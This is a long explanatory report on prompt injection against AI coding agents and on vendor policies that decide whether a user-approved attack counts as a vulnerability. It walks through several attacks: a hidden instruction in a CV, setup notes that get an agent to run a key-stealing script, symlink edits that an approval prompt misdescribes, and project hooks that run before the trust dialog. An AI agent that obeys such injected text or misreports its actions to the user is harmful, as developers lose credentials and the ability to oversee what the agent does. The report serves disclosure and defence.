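# Who Is Responsible When a Prompt-Injection Attack Succeeds After the User Clicks "Approve"

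## How approval prompts work and why responsibility is disputed

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on the developer's machine. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are among the best known. Each combines a language model, which only produces text, with an ordinary program that acts on that text. When the model's output requests an edit or a command, the program checks the request against its permission rules and may carry it out or refuse it. Often it first shows the user an approval prompt, which asks whether to proceed.

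Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, writes in its permissions documentation that instructions in a conversation or in a project's notes can affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. The user can change what the program allows with one click, and some attacks work by getting the user to click. When one succeeds, the vendor and the researcher who found the attack often disagree about whether the product has a security bug or the user accepted a risk.

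### Indirect prompt injection

The attacks are indirect prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in content the AI reads, such as a file or web page, steer what it does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues and Liu and colleagues with introducing and systematising the concept. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, it is treating data in the CV as an instruction.

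SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and developers have largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the form's contents as a command. Language models have no such guarantee. A model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the text of any file the agent opens as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and uses it only to predict the next token. Training can make a model more likely to follow the user's words, and developers can mark file contents as data. David C regards such measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks, and he thinks that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection.

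According to the survey, Maloyan and colleagues measured attack success rates of 50–80% against coding agents including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The survey dates from April 2026, so those tests predate this autumn's models.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. A web page's author can decide what the page contains but has no right to redefine the task of a user whose agent reads it. The user does have authority over the task, so rejecting an approval prompt stops the attacker's instruction, while approving it gives the instruction the authority it lacked.

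David C also cites a design rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A coding agent opened in a stranger's project does roughly the reverse, because it reads the stranger's files with the developer's privileges. In many products, the approval prompt is the main safeguard against instructions in those files causing the agent to misuse those privileges.

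### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar open-source project and asks a coding agent to get it running. The setup notes contain a passage, easy for a human reader to miss, that describes one of the project's scripts as a required check. The model reads the notes and outputs a request to run the script. The program displays a prompt with the script's name and a short description, such as "run the project's checks". The developer asked for this kind of help and clicks yes. The script performs some checks, but it also copies the developer's access keys to a server controlled by the attacker.

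Nobody in the debate doubts that the attacker, who wrote the injected passage, is the wrongdoer. But attackers are usually anonymous and out of reach, so people argue about who else is responsible.

The model was the next point where the attack could have failed. It might have flagged that the request for the script came from a file, not the developer. Vendors train models to do this, but for the reasons above, none can promise that a model will do it every time.

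Another candidate for responsibility is whoever designed the prompt, since they decided what the developer would see. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the command `npm test`, the description "Run the test suite" and a notice that the command requires approval, followed by the possible answers. All of this is accurate, but `npm test` runs whatever command the project's author has stored under the name "test", and the sample doesn't show whether the idea of running it came from the developer's own request or from a file. A designer could add the origin of the request or the contents of the script, but the prompt would be longer and fewer people would read it.

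Finally, the developer could have opened the script before answering the prompt. Anthropic recommends reviewing suggested commands, checking proposed changes to critical files and using virtual machines to run scripts. A developer who followed this advice would probably have been safe. But that is a lot to ask at every prompt, and there is separate evidence on how often people manage it.

### Trust prompts, approval prompts and sandboxes

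Before any approval prompt, the developer in the example would probably have seen a trust prompt. It appears once, when a user first opens an agent in a folder, and asks whether they trust that folder. Code editors have similar features. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* lets users decide whether the editor and its extensions may run a project's code without their explicit approval, and folders they do not trust stay in Restricted Mode.

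For a coding agent, the user's answer to the trust dialog matters largely because of project settings. These configuration files are stored inside the project, so whoever wrote the project controls them, and they can grant the agent permissions in advance. Claude Code applies a project's permission-granting rules only after the user accepts the trust dialog, which lists them. Rules that only restrict the agent take effect regardless. Other vendors' dialogs vary in how much help they give. Mistral lists the relevant files when a user opens its agent Vibe in a new folder, but warns that the dialog does not analyse them and that users should review them. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, the dialog in Google's agent flags dangerous settings, such as those that approve certain tools automatically.

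Project settings can also name MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server runs with the user's own privileges, so starting one from a stranger's settings amounts to running a stranger's program. Claude Code asks about these servers separately from its trust dialog. In headless mode, where an agent runs without a user present, it shows neither prompt. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

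An approval prompt covers one action. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a prompt before file edits and most commands, but it runs a built-in set of read-only commands without one. The user can approve an action once or tell the program to stop asking. That standing permission lasts for the rest of the session for file edits, and carries over to later sessions in the same repository for commands. A prompt protects the user only if the program waits for the answer before acting. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, the security company Wiz found that Windsurf, another coding agent, wrote changes to disk before showing the Accept and Reject buttons, so rejecting a change could only undo it.

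Fewer Claude Code users now have to approve every step. By late October 2026, Anthropic had made Auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code. In this mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and users are asked to make only some decisions.

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files a command can change and which servers it can contact, and these limits apply even if the user has approved the command. In the example, a sandbox that allowed connections only to approved servers would have stopped the script from sending the keys to the attacker. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, since an agent could leak keys if the network were open or escape the sandbox if file access were. The article also gives "approval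 fatigue" as a reason for building one, because people who click "approve" all day may stop paying attention. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

The same article's claim that a sandbox leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated" is too strong for the product as a whole. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments cautions that, on its own, the sandboxed command tool constrains only shell commands, not the agent's other tools. The sandbox also notifies the user when a command tries to reach something outside it and lets the user allow the attempt, so the user can still face an approval prompt.

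### What the vendor promises and what it asks of the user

In security engineering, a security boundary is a separation that a vendor promises to enforce, and crossing one counts as a vulnerability. The vendor's threat model describes which attackers and situations its product should withstand. Much of the dispute over approval prompts is about whether a prompt is such a boundary or a convenience for a user who remains in charge.

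Anthropic has changed how it describes the limit on where Claude Code can write files. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Code wrote only to the project folder unless the user gave explicit permission, "creating a clear security boundary". In the entry it published by late October, Anthropic wrote more bluntly that "The boundary is a permission prompt" and that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. Someone who read the June text could fairly treat an unexpected write outside the folder as a broken promise. That complaint is harder to make under the October text, because it says the protection depends on the user's answer.

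Under the heading "User responsibility", Anthropic writes, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." Anthropic has used this sentence since at least September 2025. Until at least August 2026, it came after another sentence, "Claude Code only has the permissions you grant it", which has since been removed. Users can review only what the program shows them or what they can find out for themselves. Anthropic does not say there what follows if the approval prompt describes the action wrongly or leaves out the part that matters, as happened in several of the disputed cases.

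### From report to fix or refusal

A researcher who finds a way to abuse an approval prompt normally reports it to the vendor privately. Anthropic takes reports through its program on HackerOne, a platform that many companies use for this purpose, and asks for detailed steps to reproduce the problem and time to address it before the researcher goes public. During triage, reviewers try to reproduce the behaviour, judge its severity and compare it with the vendor's threat model and the program's written scope, which varies a good deal between vendors.

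If the report passes, the vendor fixes the product and usually publishes an advisory. The flaw may get a CVE (a public identifier for a recognised software vulnerability) and a severity score out of ten, and the researcher may get a bounty. *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* (Crosley, 2026) discusses two advisories that Anthropic published for Claude Code on March 18 and April 24, 2026. Each concerned a way for a project to get past the trust dialog, and each carried a score of 7.7. Anthropic therefore accepts that bypassing a prompt is a vulnerability, but it disagrees with researchers about cases where the prompt appeared and the user approved it.

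A report that fails triage is often "closed as informative", which means that the vendor acknowledges it but does not treat it as a vulnerability. Other reports stall. Vendors can also respond differently to the same flaw. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a weakness in plugin updates that required no approval from the user. The research group AIR found it in May 2026 and told four vendors in June. When the story became public in September, Anthropic had patched Claude Code and OpenAI had patched its agent Codex. Microsoft had shipped no fix for Copilot, and Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

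After a refusal, the vendor usually tells users nothing and issues no advisory to update. A company's security team has no CVE identifier to track, and scanners that check installed versions against CVE lists don't flag the problem. The researcher often receives no bounty, which makes similar reports less likely.

A vendor that disputes a vulnerability may still improve its product. In July 2026 Wiz published GhostApproval, an attack in which a coding agent asks permission to edit one file and changes another. Anthropic disputed that Claude Code was vulnerable, but current versions warn about the trick, according to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026). Anthropic said it had shipped the warning as routine hardening before Wiz's private report. Users of older versions must update to get the warning, and without an advisory they have no particular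 reason to hurry.

Both researchers and vendors have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for firms that sell security products, and a striking attack is good advertising. Vendors benefit from a narrow definition of what counts as a vulnerability, because accepting a report means fixing the flaw and admitting it publicly.

### The two positions

On one view, approval transfers responsibility to the user. A coding agent is meant to do what its user permits, and the developer could have typed the same harmful command into a terminal without it. The software cannot determine what the developer intends, so it prompts the developer, who is then responsible for the decision. If every harmful action that a user approved counted as a vulnerability, vendors would have to call their products defective whenever someone was careless, and no fix could resolve the problem as long as some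 injections get through. Anthropic made a similar argument to Wiz, replying that the developer had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit, which put the scenario "outside our threat model". Some of the vendors' critics support part of this view. The security firm Checkmarx has published its own attack on approval prompts, but its *Claude Code Security* lists careless approval of dangerous actions among the risks for which Claude Code cannot compensate.

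On the other view, approval counts only if the vendor's prompt showed the user what would happen. Wiz calls GhostApproval an informed-consent bypass. The Hacker News reports that in Wiz's test of Claude Code, the agent's reasoning had identified the sensitive file, but the prompt named only the harmless one. A developer could have read the whole prompt and still approved the edit. The vendor designs the prompt, and here the program already had the information the user lacked, so responsibility should stay with the vendor. Anthropic applies a similar principle elsewhere in the same product. According to its documentation on permissions, Claude Code offers to stop asking about an action only when the prompt can show everything that this answer would allow.

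The second view seems stronger when the prompt names the wrong file, and the first when the user approves a deletion that the prompt fully described. Many cases fall in between. With `npm test`, for example, the user approves the exact command that runs, but the project's author decides what it does. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Wiz itself presented it as an unsettled design question whether a coding tool should shield its users from a deceptive project or leave that to their judgement.

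## What vendors' written rules count as a security bug

Windows and Office began asking users for permission about twenty years ago, long before coding agents existed, and Microsoft needed a policy for reports of attacks that tricked users into granting it. It adopted different policies for different permission prompts, and today's rules for agents resemble several of them.

### Permission prompts before coding agents

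Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) with Windows Vista in 2007. Many people at the time used Windows from an administrator account, so any program they started could change the whole system. Under UAC, programs start with ordinary rights. If a program needs more rights, Windows dims the screen and asks the user whether to allow it.

User Account Control (UAC) looks like a barrier between malware and the rest of the machine, but Microsoft does not promise to enforce it. Mark Russinovich, a senior Windows engineer at the company, wrote in February 2007 that UAC was not a security boundary, and Microsoft takes the same position in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws get a security update. The restricted program and the fully privileged one run as the same user and share that user's files and settings, so the restricted one has many ways to influence the other, and criminals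 use them. MITRE's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives the example of Raspberry Robin, malware that bypasses UAC to raise its own privileges. When a researcher reports such a bypass, Microsoft's rules usually do not require the company to fix it.

Vendors of coding agents promise more than Microsoft does for UAC. Anthropic and Google have both accepted reports of attacks that skipped an approval prompt, the kind of report Microsoft rejects for UAC. Microsoft has since built a stronger version, called Administrator protection, which still requires the user's approval but runs approved programs under a hidden account, separate from the user's other programs. Microsoft treats that separation as a security boundary.

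Microsoft changed the prompt for Office macros, which are small programs stored inside documents. For years Office blocked macros until the user clicked "Enable Content" on a yellow bar. Criminals wrote in their documents that readers had to click the button to see the text, and many did. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for files from the internet. Word, Excel and three other Office programs on Windows would instead block the macros and show a warning with a link to more information. Microsoft began the rollout that April, paused it in July after user complaints and resumed it later that month.

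A user who needs the macro can still unblock the file in its properties, but can no longer enable the macro with one click in the attacker's document. The security firm Proofpoint counted about two-thirds fewer attacks with macro attachments in June 2022 than in October 2021. Part of the drop came before the new default had reached most users, and attackers moved to other file types, such as disk images and shortcuts. Microsoft changed the default because it decided that too many people were pressing the old button, but it never declared the button a vulnerability.

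Apple has made a similar change in macOS. *Hardening the override flag* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how users could once turn off Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded applications, with a single terminal command. On macOS 15, that command only refers them to System Settings. A script alone can no longer make a lasting change, which requires either a person working through the settings or an organisation's management profile. The same idea applies to agents that run terminal commands, since an injected instruction can invoke any override available as a command.

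Workspace Trust, which Microsoft added to Visual Studio Code in 2021, most closely resembles the trust prompts in coding agents. When opening an unfamiliar folder, the user has to say whether they trust the people who wrote its files. The danger lies in what the files do, however, and a developer who has just downloaded a stranger's project often knows little about either the people or the files. Microsoft advises anyone unsure to stay in Restricted Mode and read the code there, but that doesn't work for running an agent. ndevtk (2026) notes in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* that the chat panel does not load in an untrusted workspace. A developer therefore has to mark a project as trusted before the agent can help judge whether it is safe.

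### What a required click does to a severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard method for rating flaws from zero to ten. One of its inputs, user interaction, records whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part in the attack. In version 3.1, this input is one factor in a product:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

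The last factor is 0.85 if the attack needs no action from a user and 0.62 if it does. The scorer adds the result to a separate figure for the damage and rounds up. The same two weights appear in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, which adapts this kind of scoring to AI.

A flaw in older versions of Claude Code shows how requiring user interaction lowers a vulnerability's score. Even if a user forbade the agent to read a file, the agent could still read it through a symbolic link (a file-system entry that redirects to another file). Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-40539 · Anthropic · Claude-Code* (2025) gives this flaw, CVE-2025-59829, a score of 6.5, with user interaction required. The score combines about 2.8 for exploitability and about 3.6 for damage. If the attack had not required user interaction, exploitability would have been about 3.9 and the score 7.5.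 The requirement therefore lowers the score by one point and moves the flaw from the "high" band to "medium", but the flaw still counts as a vulnerability, with a CVE and a fix.

Version 4.0 of CVSS splits required user interaction into two kinds. Interaction is passive if the user does something ordinary, such as opening a page, and active if the user takes a specific, conscious step. The specification's examples of active interaction include accepting a security warning, so an attack that needs a click on "approve" would normally count as active. CVSS therefore still scores flaws that work only after the user has accepted a warning, but it rates them lower.

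Scores from different assessors need careful comparison. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-59829* lists the same Claude Code flaw at only 2.3 under version 4.0, with passive interaction. That assessment also rated the loss of confidentiality as low instead of high and assumed that certain conditions had to be in place before the attack could work, so the click does not account for the gap.

People can't use CVSS to decide whether an approved action is a vulnerability, because they score a flaw only after someone has accepted it as a vulnerability. A vendor's own rules matter more for that decision.

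### What a refusal can mean

When a vendor turns down a report, it may be making one of three different claims, but journalists tend to call all three rejections.

The vendor may hold that the product is working as designed and the behaviour is not a vulnerability, in which case it owes users neither a fix nor an advisory. Google gave this kind of answer to Adversa AI, a security firm whose SymJack attack gets a coding agent to overwrite its own settings. According to SecurityWeek, Google considered explicit user approval to be intended behaviour.

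By contrast, a vendor that calls something a known issue usually concedes that the product has a problem. The vendor or an earlier reporter has already found it, so the new report earns no reward, but users stay exposed until the vendor fixes it. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) records that Cursor closed the report of the same attack as a duplicate and acknowledged the attack as another way to exploit the flaw reported earlier. Adversa's summary table nonetheless lists Cursor under "Declined", along with Google, which denied the flaw.

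Finally, a vendor can decline to pay for a report without judging whether the flaw is real. Anthropic's bounty policy, for example, excludes from rewards any widely publicised zero-day vulnerability that has no patch or has had one for less than thirty days. These are real vulnerabilities, but Anthropic doesn't want to pay people for reporting what is already widely known.

"Out of scope" is the least informative of the usual phrases because vendors use it both for vulnerabilities they don't pay bounties for and for behaviour they consider correct. A reader who sees it in a news story needs the relevant clause of the vendor's rules to know which one the vendor meant.

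### Anthropic's bounty policy

The policy that Anthropic published on HackerOne on 7 May 2026 does not mention prompt injection by name. The nearest clause places "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, out of scope and refers researchers to a separate email address. Anthropic describes the program as a search for flaws in its infrastructure and code, so an injection that gets past a check in Claude Code's software would seem to qualify. A reviewer could still stretch the exclusion to cover it, since the attack works through the model's output.

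The first of Anthropic's two notes on permission concerns attacks that bypass the permission prompt for commands. Anthropic was working on a broader fix and still welcomed reports, but warned that it would probably close many as duplicates. These bypasses are therefore known issues, and running a command without the required prompt counts as a flaw.

The second note covers the mode in which Claude Code accepts its own edits automatically. In that mode the agent can change any file in the current folder, and other software on the machine may then execute some of those files. Anthropic says this is the responsibility of the user who enables the mode and "is not considered to be a vulnerability in Claude Code". That argument depends on the user having turned the mode on, so it would be harder to apply to Auto mode, which is now the default and which a user may not have chosen.

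Neither note covers a user who saw a prompt and approved the action. The policy also doesn't mention folder trust, so the sources for Anthropic's position on that are its documentation and its replies to researchers, such as its answer to Wiz about GhostApproval.

Anthropic excludes social engineering and phishing from rewards. An injected instruction that presents a harmful script as a routine check resembles social engineering carried out through the agent. It is not clear from the wording whether Anthropic reads the exclusion that way, and the exclusion would affect only the payment. A researcher may also receive $100 if a report leads Anthropic to describe a risk better in its documentation.

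### When the symbolic-link exclusion appeared

Adversa says Anthropic's reviewers closed the SymJack report under another rule, which is missing from the May 2026 policy. Under that rule, the program excluded symbolic links and aliased commands (short names that stand for longer commands) used to get past permission prompts.

Until May 2026, Anthropic ran a separate, unpaid disclosure program on HackerOne. The program's policy history (Anthropic, 2026) has ten versions, from 6 August 2024 to its closing on 7 May 2026. None contains this exclusion or mentions Claude Code. The policy covered websites and other internet-facing systems. Only the first version had a general rule on user behaviour, which excluded issues that "require unlikely user interaction by the victim". Anthropic dropped that rule within a month, well before it released Claude Code.

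The exclusion was on a different page of the same program, which listed the products in scope and their special conditions. Around 8 May 2026, a Hacker News user called bredren copied the wording into a comment under Armor1AI's *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861*, a post about an escape from Claude Code's sandbox. The copied text listed "Using aliased commands, symlinks or other environment-specific settings to bypass permission prompts" as out of scope. The commenter claimed to have found the sandbox problem in August 2025 and run into this exclusion then.

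Wiz sent Anthropic its GhostApproval report in mid-February 2026. In ThreatCluster's copy of Wiz's account, Anthropic's reply dates the report to nine days after a 5 February release. Adversa published SymJack on 26 May. The exclusion was already on the page of a program that stopped taking reports on 7 May, so Anthropic almost certainly didn't write it in response to Adversa's publication. If bredren remembers the August date correctly, the exclusion also preceded Wiz's report by about six months, but bredren is the only source for that date and the policy history can't confirm it. Anthropic did revise the main policy on 23 February, shortly after Wiz's report, but the change concerned unverified and AI-written submissions.

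Even with the date settled, people could disagree about what the exclusion covers. Adversa reads it as a rule about symbolic links that developers set up on their own machines, and the words "other environment-specific settings" support that reading. A symbolic link that an attacker plants in a project is not part of the developer's environment in any ordinary sense. But the text lists symbolic links without specifying who must have made them, and a reviewer who applied it literally would close Adversa's report. Adversa concedes that both readings are defensible.

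The exclusion left some symbolic-link attacks in scope. Anthropic accepted CVE-2025-59829 and also CVE-2026-25724, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) dates to 6 February 2026. In both cases, the user had explicitly denied the agent access to a file, and a link bypassed the denial. Anthropic evidently believes Claude Code must enforce a user's refusal. The exclusion covered attacks on the approval prompt, where the user might still approve the action.

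The May 2026 bounty policy doesn't repeat the exclusion. That doesn't prove Anthropic has dropped it, since the old version was never in the main policy either. Anthropic promises that vulnerabilities disclosed before a policy change remain subject to the earlier text, and it said it would keep handling reports already in the closed program as before.

### Google's reward rules and the Antigravity list

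Google's first criteria for bug reports about AI products, published in October 2023, cover prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account or property (Google, 2023). Issues Google already knows about are not eligible for a reward. Since October 2025, Google has run a separate reward program for AI products, whose leading category covers attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions on a victim's account or data.

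The known-issues rule became important in November 2025, when Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent. Rehberger (2025), in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, found five problems in it, including ways for injected text to run commands and steal files. He had reported some of them in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed. He writes that Google began to document such problems publicly only after researchers started reporting them. He guesses that the release surprised Google's security team.

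According to Willison, the resulting list included data theft and code execution by prompt injection through Antigravity's browser agent, both as problems Google was working to fix. Google also acknowledged there that nothing enforced the agent's caution with sensitive files. Publishing the list let users learn of the danger before a fix existed, but it also meant that later researchers couldn't earn a reward for the same findings. One of them reported that Google had labelled his finding "intended behavior", which is hard to reconcile with a promise to fix it. Google's replies can therefore blur the same distinction that press accounts do.

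The list makes an exception for users who want to approve each command themselves. By default, Antigravity's model decides which terminal commands are safe enough to run without asking. According to ndevtk's quotation of the list, Google asks researchers to file a report if commands run while the automatic execution policy is "Off". Google therefore accepts that an attack which bypasses the approval prompt under that setting is a reportable flaw.

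CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security found injected instructions could run code in Secure Mode, the strictest setting in Google's Antigravity, because the checks did not cover one of the agent's tools. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. The flaw gave an attacker much the same power as the injections on the known-issues list, but in this case Secure Mode failed to enforce a restriction that Google had promised.

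Other Google policies can exclude an attack that does depend on the user. Lumia Security's *The space race looking for security issues in Google's Antigravity* reports that Google ignores attacks that require access to the victim's own machine, and that it dismissed one of Lumia's reports on that ground. In a reply posted in the forum thread *share.google returns HTTP 200 for HEAD but 301 for GET*, Google declined to treat a problem with its link service as a security bug because it mainly helped social engineering. Google said that fixing such problems does little to reduce users' overall exposure. Its point was that an attacker who can't deceive people one way will find another. That case didn't involve agents, but the reasoning would fit many attacks on approval prompts, and it differs from blaming the user.

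Google's lists and criteria contain no general rule on trusted folders. When Google rejected SymJack, it described the attack as one that users carry out on themselves, because the victim has to download the malicious project and approve the command. That description fits a user who types a dangerous command they thought of themselves, but it fits less well when a stranger wrote the project and the instructions that led to the command.

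### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft addresses user interaction more directly than the others. Its severity classification for AI systems was first published in August 2023. The version in force in November 2024 rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any action by the user. If the attack needs "one or more clicks", Microsoft rates it Important, one level lower. Microsoft treats an injection that only changes what the model writes as a content issue and handles it separately.

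This follows the logic of CVSS, and Microsoft applies the same logic to ordinary software. Under its general severity rules, Microsoft may reduce a Critical flaw in a server product to Important if the attack requires user interaction. The click affects how urgently Microsoft responds, but the AI classification has no rule that a flaw stops being a flaw because a user agreed to something.

This doesn't commit Microsoft to accepting every attack of this kind. The classification doesn't distinguish a click on a harmless-looking link from a click on a permission prompt, and it doesn't mention trusted folders. Reviewers could therefore accept that a flaw requiring "one or more clicks" is still rated Important, yet decide that a user who approved a command in a folder they had declared trustworthy was simply using the product. Microsoft (2023) also presented the AI classification as an update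 to its existing rules, not a complete list, so its treatment of UAC remains available as a precedent. Microsoft could draw on either one when an agent's permission prompt fails, and the two support opposite conclusions.

### OpenAI's two programs

OpenAI runs a security bounty for conventional vulnerabilities and, since 25 March 2026, a safety bounty for problems that pose a real risk of harm even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The safety bounty's first category is third-party prompt injection. To qualify, attacker-written text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that the safety program covers Codex.

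This removes a problem that the other programs leave to the reviewer, because a researcher can be paid without first persuading OpenAI that the attack crossed a security boundary. However, OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention approval prompts or trusted folders, so it isn't clear whether a test in which the researcher clicks "approve" counts as a success toward the 50% threshold. If an attack always produces the malicious request but real users would approve it only one time in five, its success rate could be 100% or 20%, depending on what counts as a success.

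In November 2024, Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* highlighted a rule that running code inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox was out of scope, because the sandbox exists to run code. Researchers who thought they had escaped the sandbox had to include output that identified the machine. That boundary is technical, and anyone can check whether an attack has crossed it, but there is no equivalent test for an approval prompt. When Adversa sent SymJack to OpenAI's program, OpenAI cited the user's approval of the copy command as a reason to treat the report as a false positive.

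OpenAI reserves the right to move reports between its security and safety programs. It could therefore reject a user-approved injection as a security vulnerability but accept it as a safety problem. Neither Anthropic's bounty policy nor Microsoft's classification provides for this.

### One report under four sets of rules

The table sets out how the four vendors' texts treat the points that decide most disputes.

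| Vendor and date of text | Prompt injection | User approval | Trusted folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bounty policy, 7 May 2026 | Not named; model responses are out of scope | Bypassing the command prompt is a flaw; effects of auto-accepted edits are the user's responsibility | Not mentioned |
| Google, reward criteria, October 2023; Antigravity list, from November 2025 | In scope in 2023 if invisible to the victim; several Antigravity attacks are known issues | Invites reports if commands run while automatic execution is off | No general rule |
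| Microsoft, AI severity classification, August 2023, as of November 2024 | Critical or Important if it exposes a user's data or privileges | One or more clicks lower Critical to Important | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, safety bounty, 25 March 2026 | In scope if harmful and reproducible at least half the time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Suppose the setup-notes attack, in which a developer approves a stranger's script that steals their access keys, works on an agent from each of these vendors. The developer has accepted the trust prompt, and the approval prompt shows the script's correct name. A researcher reproduces the attack in six out of ten attempts, clicking yes at the prompt each time, and sends the same report to all four companies.

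Anthropic would probably close the report as informative. The approval prompt appeared and named the right script, so the researcher did not bypass it, and Anthropic's documentation makes the user responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. At best, the researcher might receive the $100 reward for an improvement to the documentation.

Google's answer would depend on whether the developer had turned off automatic execution. If so, Antigravity would have shown the prompt as promised, and Google would probably call the approved command intended behaviour. With the default setting, the model might have run the script without approval, and Google would be more likely to file the report under known issues. The researcher gets no reward in either case, but Google has undertaken to work only on the known issues, so a developer who chose the more careful setting has less claim to a fix.

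Read literally, Microsoft's classification is the most favourable to counting such an attack as a security bug. It rates the theft of another person's data by prompt injection as Important when the attack needs a click. To reject such a report, reviewers would have to apply a different principle, such as the one behind UAC.

OpenAI's security reviewers might reject the report because the user approved the command. The company's safety program could still accept it, since the keys are sensitive information and the attack succeeded in six of ten attempts, which is above the threshold. With four successes in ten, the same report would not qualify, even though a developer whose keys were stolen would be harmed just as much.

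In a variant of this case, the prompt names a harmless file, but a symbolic link sends the edit to a sensitive one. The developer can no longer discover the danger by reading the prompt carefully, which should strengthen the report with every vendor. Under Anthropic's old exclusion, however, the change could weaken the report, because the symbolic link itself gave reviewers a reason to close it. The ratings in Microsoft's classification and the threshold in OpenAI's safety program would stay the same, since neither company includes the prompt's accuracy as a criterion in those texts. Google fixed the flaw that Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes but declined a similar report from Adversa.

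## The folder-trust prompt: code that runs before it, after it and without it

A project can contain settings that start programs on the computer of anyone who opens it in a coding agent. Vendors added this for the convenience of teams. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) explains that a developer who downloads a colleague's project also gets the team's Claude Code configuration. This configuration can name MCP servers and define hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed moments, such as the start of a session or the end of an edit. A team might use a hook to reformat every file the agent changes. In a stranger's project, the same settings can start any program the stranger chose.

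An attack of this kind usually doesn't need the language model. The program around the model reads the settings and starts the servers, so the attacker only has to get past the user. Strictly speaking, this is a malicious configuration, not a prompt injection, but vendors respond to both by pointing out that the user agreed.

The strength of that answer depends on when the program starts. Anthropic has repeatedly accepted reports of programs that started before the user answered the trust prompt, but it declined a report about programs that started right after the user said yes. An automated build has no user to ask, and Google fixed a flaw affecting such builds that had a severity score of 10.0.

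### Programs that started before the user answered

Donenfeld and Vanunu, writing for the security company Check Point, reported CVE-2025-59536 to Anthropic on 3 September 2025. Claude Code was supposed to get the user's approval before starting a project's MCP servers, but the project's own settings could approve them in advance. The researchers tested this with a server whose start command opened the calculator. When they launched Claude Code, the calculator appeared on top of the trust dialog before anyone could have read it. Anthropic had a fix by 22 September and published the CVE on 3 October. In the advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces, Anthropic attributed the flaw to a bug in its implementation of the dialog.

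The fix made MCP servers wait for the user's answer. Claude Code still accepted a project's approval of its own servers, which took effect once the user trusted the folder. TrustFall later relied on this behavior.

Over the next few months, researchers found other programs that Claude Code ran before the trust dialog. When it checked which version of Yarn, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, was on the machine, the check could run code named in the project's Yarn configuration, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). Claude Code also ran Git, the version-control program, to gather information about the project, and Git's settings can name further programs to run. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, reports that version 2.0.34 no longer ran the risky Git command before the dialog. But version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before it, and Nizry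 got one of them to start a program of his choice. He also found that two kinds of setting in Claude Code's own configuration could run commands before the dialog. Anthropic had fixed all of these by 16 December 2025.

Other vendors have made the same mistake. Nizry points out that the same Git command let attackers bypass the trust dialog in versions of Visual Studio Code before 1.63.1, and that JetBrains' editors had a similar flaw. Crosley nevertheless contrasts Claude Code with Visual Studio Code, writing that Visual Studio Code's core folder-trust feature has had no published bypass since its release in 2021.

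CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a customer to Anthropic. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. When Donenfeld and Vanunu redirected the traffic through their own machine, they saw several requests go out before they had answered the trust dialog, each containing their full API key. An attacker with the key could have run up charges on the account and read or deleted files in the shared workspace, including those of colleagues who might never have opened the malicious project. The researchers reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later.

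Accounts of that fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now holds back all network requests until the user accepts the dialog. In *TrustFall*, Adversa AI's report of 7 May 2026, Utevsky describes the fix as blocking the setting in project files. If Claude Code only delays the requests, it could still send the key to an attacker once a user trusts the wrong project. Blocking the setting would protect that user too.

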